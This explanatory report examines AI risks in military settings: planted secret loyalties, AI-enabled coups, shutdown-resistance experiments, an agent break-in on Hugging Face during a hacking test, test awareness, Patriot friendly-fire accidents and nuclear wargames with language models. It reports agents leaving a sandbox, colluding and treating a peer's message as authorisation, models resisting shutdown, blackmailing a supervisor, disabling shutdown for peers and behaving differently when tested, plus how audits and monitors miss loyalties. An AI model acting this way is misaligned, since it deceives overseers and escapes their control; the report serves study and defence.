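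Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models of three sizes a limited secret loyalty. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage, when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The training set had about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the models when to refuse. The models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations where a different politician would benefit.

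The researchers then tried questioning the models and several other methods that examine only a model's outputs. None detected anything unless the auditors already knew which politician to ask about, and even then none succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out poisoned conversations even when they were a small share of the data, although its precision fell as that share shrank. An army that insists on seeing training records therefore has a better chance of finding a loyalty than one that tests only the delivered model. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that examine a model's internal workings, which might work better.

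Their work also suggests that a loyalty is harder to plant than a simple backdoor. Under the same conditions, a fixed trigger and response took fewer than 1,000 examples to install. Planting the loyalty took far more, and the model expressed it only in words. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, the first being that it can be trained into the model. He also thinks defenders have structural advantages.

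Deployed models can show something like a loyalty. Kwon and colleagues cite a frontier model, already in public use, that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The behaviour alone is not enough to establish whether anyone intended it.

### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that military AI with secret loyalties could let a small group seize power. A coup normally needs many people to obey, from the officers who pass on orders to the soldiers who carry them out, and any of them can refuse or stall. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The head of the special forces later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out, though Yoon denied giving it. Within hours, the lawmakers voted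 to end martial law.

Machines that obey whoever controls their software would remove that check. A plotter might not need to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

The attackers in such a coup may be the leaders who control the system. An operator must have lawful authority, so a president who orders drones to surround parliament to stay in office is no longer acting as the operator. The operator is then the army as an institution, bound by the constitution, and the president is subverting its weapons. Passwords and encryption would not stop the president, who already holds the credentials, even if the weapons had no faults and accepted only authenticated commands.

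Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup carried out with AI, one of which is to build models that are secretly loyal to the plotter. This route suits people who do not command troops, such as the head of an AI company or a foreign intelligence service. They would plant the loyalty in a model and wait for armed forces to depend on it. If AI systems come to do much of the work of building later ones, a loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors. The plotter might then compromise a military system years later without tampering with it directly.

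A government could openly instruct suppliers to make military AI obey the head of state personally, and present this as a way to strengthen civilian control. Nobody would have to hide anything from the engineers. The arrangement would become dangerous when the head of state gave an unlawful order, because carrying it out would no longer require officers who might refuse.

The third route, exclusive access to advanced AI, does not depend on loyalties built into the weapons. A few people with a model far ahead of everyone else's could run thousands of copies of it to plan a coup, break into opposing units' networks or design new weapons. Until now, that work has required the cooperation of many experts. The value of exclusive access depends on how long it lasts. If open-weight models continue to trail by 3 to 12 months, as the Singapore Consensus estimates, the group would have to use its lead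 to secure lasting power within about a year.

### Obstacles to a plot

Many states divide their armed forces among rival services, partly to prevent coups. A plotter who controls the army's drones still faces an air force and a police force with their own weapons. But rival services resist only if they understand what is happening and expect others to join them. A plotter who controls the command network could delay their resistance by sending false reports.

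Buying AI from several suppliers helps more against a coup than against sabotage. Suppose a military uses three independent suppliers, and an attacker has a one in ten chance of corrupting each supplier's model undetected. The chance of corrupting all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The chance of corrupting at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27 per cent. A foreign saboteur may need only one, whereas a coup plotter who wants to prevent any resistance may need all three. In practice suppliers are less independent than this, because they may train on the same web pages or adapt the same open-weight model.

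Buying from several suppliers offers little protection against open loyalty, since a government can demand the same terms from each. A recent American dispute shows how hard it is to rely on suppliers as a check. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and in March the department declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal. That label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

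The courts disagreed about the label. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a California judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one, ruling that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. The dispute began over contract terms and did not concern a coup, but both sides have a serious argument. An army has reason to fear that a supplier might limit its software in wartime, but if a government can drop any supplier that sets conditions, the public has reason to worry too, because "any lawful use" does not settle who decides whether an order is lawful.

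Code audits can find conventional malware and show who has permission to command a system, and so expose an open loyalty, but they cannot find a loyalty hidden in a model's weights. If the leadership is the attacker, it may also appoint the auditors, so an audit is more useful when the auditors answer to a parliament or a court.

The need for secrecy is probably the greatest obstacle to planting a loyalty. Someone has to prepare the training data, run the training and check that the loyalty works, and any colleague who notices could expose the plot. AI reduces the number of people involved. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write their poisoned documents, and Lamerton and Roger used two models to generate conversations.

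A plotter also can't rehearse a coup, so the loyalty would have to work the first time, in a situation that nobody had been able to test fully. If ten independent decisions each had a 70 per cent chance of going the plotter's way, the rate in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, all ten would do so less than 3 per cent of the time. According to a comment published under Davidson and colleagues' article, anyone who replaces soldiers with AI also has to trust it without human forces to keep it in check, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

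Most armed forces will still need many people in 2029. A dozen soldiers operating a unit of sixty drones can refuse to launch them, just as infantry can refuse to march. But a plotter would have to win over only those dozen people to send sixty armed machines, so soldiers' power to stop a plot by refusing orders weakens well before it disappears.

Davidson and colleagues recommend building military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide. But such a system could also refuse a lawful order by mistake, and its commander may not have time to correct the error.

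## AI systems that act against their instructions

An AI system may also disobey its operators even if nobody has tampered with it and it has no hostile purpose. An agent can usually pursue almost any goal more effectively if it keeps running and gains more money, computing power or access. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it under the name "instrumental convergence", because very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

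### Why a harmless goal could lead to resistance

The philosopher Thorstad sets out the argument in three steps in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent is more likely to reach its goal if it survives, across a wide range of goals and situations. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to survive, and so to avoid shutdown. This could apply to the drone unit's planning agent even if it did not fear death, because an agent told to finish a strike plan by dawn will fail if the staff switch it off at midnight.

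Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, turned a version of this into a theorem. Suppose the planning agent values a finished plan at 10 points and an unfinished one at zero. There is a 30 per cent chance that the staff will switch it off if it does nothing, and a 10 per cent chance if it interferes with the switch. Its expected scores are:

- leaving the switch alone: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- interfering: 0.9 × 10 = 9

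An agent that cares only about this score will interfere. If it preferred shutdown to carrying on, the same reasoning would lead it to try to get the staff to switch it off. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about results and has no reluctance to interfere as such. If interfering itself lowered that option's score by 3 points, to 6, the agent would leave the switch alone. Developers may be able to train such a reluctance into a model, so the danger the theorem describes depends on how they train it.

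Thorstad has two main objections to the informal argument. The first is that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and survival can help one goal while harming another. Whether the agent resists shutdown then depends on how much weight it gives each goal, which the argument does not specify. The second is that predictions of human extinction require an agent to resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe, which would defeat many of the goals it might have.

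The second objection is weaker for military systems because an agent that would never risk ending civilisation might still delay a shutdown to finish its strike plan, and one wrong strike can kill a platoon. The first objection still applies in full, because a planning agent that gives enough weight to its operators' wishes will stop when they tell it to.

### The drone that never killed its operator

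IoT World Today's *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* describes a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a conference in Britain in 2023. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, and it killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. He said that after its trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

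No such simulation took place. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military (Full Fact, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*). Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run one (Task & Purpose, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*).

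The story illustrates a real difficulty with reinforcement learning, in which developers score a system's actions and adjust it to score higher. If a drone earns points only for destroying targets, it scores lower whenever the operator vetoes a strike. A penalty for killing the operator discourages only one way of avoiding vetoes. Developers could instead award points for obeying a veto, but if obeying earned more than a strike, the drone would score higher by aiming at targets the operator was likely to forbid.

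A system is reward hacking when it earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. It also describes a far more serious case.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running the hacking test ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Some left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

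The AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)).

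OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. But according to METR's later analysis, many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out the secret that counted as proof of success, but expected the scoring software to also check how they had obtained it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the secret, so those that already had it could have passed by submitting it, without the break-in.

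The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another justified carrying on by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One agent had stopped because of its doubts, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A headquarters that runs many agents would have to guard against the same mistake, because an agent that treats another agent's message as an order is no longer following its operator.

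The incident supports only part of the instrumental argument. As the argument predicts, many agents sought credentials and access before they had a specific use for them. But some did not put their own survival first. They agreed to experiments that would probably end their own run or make them fail their task, because the results would help the other agents.

### Who noticed, and which safeguards were off

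Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, with the help of its AI-based monitoring, and had cut the agents off by 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, the company described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said it did not know which model was responsible. It also reported the attack to the police. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, about other activity inside its network, and its staff connected the two cases the next day.

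OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI had deliberately turned off its hacking filters, as in the earlier ExploitGym tests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review used in its products. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not cover these tests. The company estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

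OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Its training had made some of this behaviour worse. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke in, copied the original and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Persistence also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

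*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic, and criticizes the company's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post does quote some, and METR quotes more. The records were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which weakens METR's account because copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have detected them.

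### Experiments on shutdown

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether agents would resist shutdown, which the Hugging Face incident was not designed to test. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

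Over more than 100,000 trials, how often models resisted shutdown depended strongly on the model and the wording of the instructions. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when they had no instruction to accept shutdown. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. An army would probably put a shutdown rule in the system prompt.

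Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that much of the resistance came from confusion. The resistance disappeared when they told three leading models to comply by continuing to request the next problem, or when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown. Thorstad adds that the study used one harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from a single model.

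These criticisms make it hard to read the results as evidence of a drive to survive. But the criticisms are less reassuring for an operator, who needs a system to stop even when the order is badly worded. A staff officer under fire may not have time to explain a shutdown order or reword it.

### Harmful choices when goals conflict

Other experiments give a model a stronger motive to misbehave. In a 2025 test, Claude 4 read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes models that protected another model by disabling shutdown processes or copying its weights elsewhere, at rates of up to 99 per cent in some conditions. If this behaviour carried over to military use, an AI monitor might fail to report the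 agent it was supposed to watch.

A model may treat such dramatic scenarios as fiction and play the expected part. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) therefore used ordinary office work. In one of its seven tasks, an agent had to save the results of a computing job before a cost-control system ended the job. The agent could export the results and request more time, as the rules required, or disable the shutdown controls. The team ran each of ten models three times on all eight versions of every task, a total of 1,680 runs.

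The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and three of the tasks accounted for 85 per cent. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the permitted route, so that the models could complete the task only by taking the shortcut, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

This is probably the most useful of these results for judging military agents, because the permitted way to do a task is often unavailable in war. An agent may need approval from a commander it cannot reach, or data from a network that is down. But the 5.1 per cent is not an estimate of how often a military agent would disobey, because it includes versions of the tasks in which the rules allowed the shortcut. The team also does not claim that the models were planning against human interests.

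### When a model suspects a test

A low rate of misbehaviour is harder to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that frontier models can reason about whether they are being evaluated, and that earlier studies found they can behave differently when they do.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why suspicion matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 per cent of scenarios and always behaves well in those. If its overall rate of misbehaviour is 3 per cent, its rate in the scenarios it takes to be real is:

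3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 per cent

The same problem affects comparisons between models. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor, it may be better behaved or only better at recognising tests, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell which. A model that was waiting to misbehave until it could succeed would also have a low rate.

Suspecting a test can also make an AI system behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and much of what they did was meant to satisfy a scorer they had partly imagined. Test scores may therefore understate or exaggerate the danger.

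Military exercises may not show how an AI planning agent would behave in a real operation. The agent may detect an exercise from invented unit names or missing casualty reports, and behave differently once the data are real. Commanders could make tests more realistic by giving the agent live data while blocking its orders from reaching weapons, though it might detect that its orders were not being carried out.

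### What carries over to a weapon

Very little of this applies to the recognition software on a small attack drone. It has no knowledge of operators or off switches, so it cannot plan to protect itself from them. The drone in Hamilton's story would have had to know that vetoes came from a person and travelled through a tower, and been able to attack either one. Narrow software can still learn unwanted behaviour from a badly designed score. If a drone always lost points in simulation for obeying a recall signal, it might learn to ignore the signal without understanding what it meant.

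The planning agent at headquarters is much closer to the systems in the experiments. It is a general model with software tools, works for hours at a time, and can read messages about its own replacement. It may also receive a task with no solution, such as finding ten targets in an area the enemy has left. An agent that behaved like those in ExploitGym might then invent targets or look for a way around the officer who checks them. Armies could also put general models in charge of vehicles, which would bring the problem closer to the weapon. Palisade's team had tried its shutdown test on a robot by the end of 2025, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026).

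*SurvAIval* (2026) distinguishes four ways an AI system can resist shutdown: open argument, delay, covert deception, and direct interference with the shutdown. Delay is a nuisance in an office, but in a military headquarters, an agent that asks for clarification of a recall order may hold it up until the drones have struck. The staff may mistake this resistance for a slow computer.

The evidence so far is about individual abilities, such as getting out of a test environment, deceiving a scorer or avoiding shutdown. Nobody has shown an AI system combining them to escape human control for good. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also distinguishes between the individual abilities and their combination. The Hugging Face incident was a deviation on the scale of severity and persistence. The agents did limited damage, and OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family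 of models, but it found another version still running six days later.

Among military systems, cyber agents would work under conditions most like those of that incident. A state that wants an agent to break into enemy networks has to remove the filters that would make it refuse, as OpenAI did for its test. The state would also want the agent to persist against difficult targets, and might let many copies share what they find. It could still keep the monitors and standing instructions, and reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible. But an agent on an enemy network may have to work for days without contact, when no monitor can reach it and nobody can tell it to stop.

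## Accidents and escalation without an attacker

Weapons have hit their own side with no hacker, planted loyalty or disobedient AI involved. The best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and uses software to classify them. Crews had to rely on those classifications, much as staff who use AI targeting tools do now, although the Patriot software was not modern AI.

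### A Tornado taken for a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado strike aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Tornado's flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

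The system then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the first wrong classification and the Tornado's destruction.

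The inquiry found many contributing causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though the crew needed to recognise only Iraq's. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had also learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

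US Central Command put more weight on the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the Army already knew that IFF was unreliable. In a briefing, it said that too few aircraft had been identified in earlier exercises and urged crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

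The sheer number of friendly aircraft made mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign, against nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Even if the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have shown crews about as many false missiles as real ones:

41,000 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 9

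### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains how this precaution contributed to the next accident. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. Commanders left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready.

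On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

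The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version, in which the launch was deliberate. Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched. In Hawley's account, the officer never intended to launch. Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand, while Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

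In a third incident, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy missile site. The battery had wrongly tracked the fighter first, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Nobody was hurt. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile can arrive before a unit gets permission to fire.

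### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to understand a problem and intervene. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread a stuck valve and made the accident worse.

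The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten components form 45 pairs, but 100 components form 4,950:

100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

Testers who check every component separately may still never test the pair of components that causes an accident. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity. The F/A-18 incident, as Hawley describes it, is an example. The standby rule was a safety measure, but it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

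The theory fits the Tornado incident less well, because people had already noticed some of the causes, including unreliable IFF, and could have corrected them. Critics of Perrow point to aircraft carriers, whose crews run complex, fast-moving operations with relatively few disasters because they train constantly and report small errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in a 1993 study of American nuclear forces and found enough close calls to favour Perrow. But the disagreement is partly about degree, because good training can make accidents rarer without making them impossible.

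### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should cast doubt on it. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this on students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. These students noticed only 59 per cent of the problems the aid failed to report, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

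Students in a laboratory have less at stake than soldiers, but they also have less reason to fear an incoming missile. Boredom was a further problem for Patriot crews. The general in charge of air-defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He warned the Army in a 1992 paper against depending on automatic mode, but the Army reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War.

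Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone sits at the controls. The Army later taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but he thinks their training is still too short. A planning agent could make the problem worse because a language model can give an officer several plausible reasons for a wrong answer, whereas a Patriot crew saw a symbol with no explanation.

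### Drone boats off California

More recent mishaps have come from the push to field large numbers of autonomous vehicles. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit the stalled one from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. The rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats.

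A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while being towed and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but rescued, and declined medical treatment. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both mishaps involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from an outside supplier. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying such software.

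Both events were minor deviations by prototypes in tests, where the Navy would expect to find faults, and nobody has reported that either boat carried a live weapon. They still matter for armed boats because they began where two suppliers' systems met, the kind of interaction Perrow warned about. Ukraine's drone boats are mostly remote-controlled, but the US Navy wants swarms that work without human command. A similar fault in such a swarm could affect many boats before a person noticed.

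### Flash war

A flash war is a conflict in which opposing automated systems respond to each other faster than commanders can intervene. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with drone boats. Each navy has programmed its boats to answer a hostile act with one that is 1.5 times as forceful. One boat stalls and drifts over the boundary, and a rival boat jams its radio. If each response takes two seconds, ten responses take 20 seconds, and the last is far more forceful than the first act:

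1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as forceful

If each response were only 0.8 times as forceful as the one before, the exchange would die down, and the tenth would have about a tenth of the original force. The outcome depends on how the two navies' rules interact. Each navy can test its own rules but cannot see its rival's, so both might approve a rule that seems moderate and still end up in a battle that neither wanted, even though their boats followed instructions exactly.

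The third Patriot incident was a small version of this. One side's false track led the other to attack, although a human pilot made that decision. The escalation stopped there partly because the battery and the fighter belonged to the same coalition, whose commanders could talk to both. Opposing forces may be unable to communicate, and may not believe each other if they can.

### The stock market crash of 2010

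People who worry about flash wars often compare them to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to American regulators, it began when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program sold at a rate based on the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

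The crash shows that automated systems can each follow their rules and still produce a result that none of their owners intended. But an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile armed forces have no shared authority that can pause them both, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

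In other ways, war is less prone to rapid escalation than a market. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, whereas a drone boat has to travel to its target and can fire only the ammunition it carries. The trading programs also reacted to prices they could all see at once, while opposing weapons detect only some of each other's actions. The comparison therefore works best for jamming and cyber operations, where a response can take a fraction of a second, and for missile defence, where crews have a minute or less. It is weakest for ground forces. No flash war is publicly known to have happened.

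### Language models in simulated crises

Escalation can also happen slowly if commanders take advice from software that tends to recommend force. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested this by having language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries that could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear strike. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, Xu and colleagues found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and that stronger reasoning did not remove the risk.

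*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a longer and more competitive simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

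In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for limited military targets. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a percentage of its games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes, or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

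GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. When a game had no deadline, it usually held back, and it lost every match against another model. When it faced a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

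### Why the 95 per cent figure can mislead

Payne built accidents into the game to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a player took a nuclear-level action, even a threat, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only escalate a crisis. Accidents happened 46 times in the 21 games. They caused two of the three all-out wars, both attributed to GPT-5.2 in the table. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

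The critique also notes that the 95 per cent figure is a share of games, not decisions. No model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in more than 11 per cent of its actions. Aggression often helped a player win, and some scenarios encouraged it. The instructions for one included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press its advantage. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways, so Payne could not isolate the effect of time pressure.

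Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the models' behaviour partly reflects their training data. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at much greater length than how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie add that a game between language models provides evidence about language models, not human leaders. This is a serious objection to using such games to predict wars, but a weaker one to using them to study what a model might advise.

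### The same question five times

The closest thing to a follow-up is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a much larger and simpler test. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios and varied their details to produce 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

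The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of these answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. These rates are far lower than Payne's, probably because each answer was a single choice, with no opponent to respond and no game to win. The team did not ask human experts the same questions, so we don't know whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

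The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but in about 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy.

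For a headquarters, this inconsistency may be as dangerous as a general tendency to escalate. Two officers who put the same question to the same model could receive opposite advice, and each might assume the model would consistently give that advice. Asking several times would reveal the problem, but staff in a crisis may ask only once. The results are harder to apply because the multiple-choice format left out options such as conditional negotiation or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the options in a small sample of crisis questions, the models did so 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions to them.

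### Nuclear false alarms

Long before language models existed, warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a training exercise as a real Soviet attack. The Air Force sent up fighters before officers checked the sensors directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused displays to show a changing number of incoming missiles.

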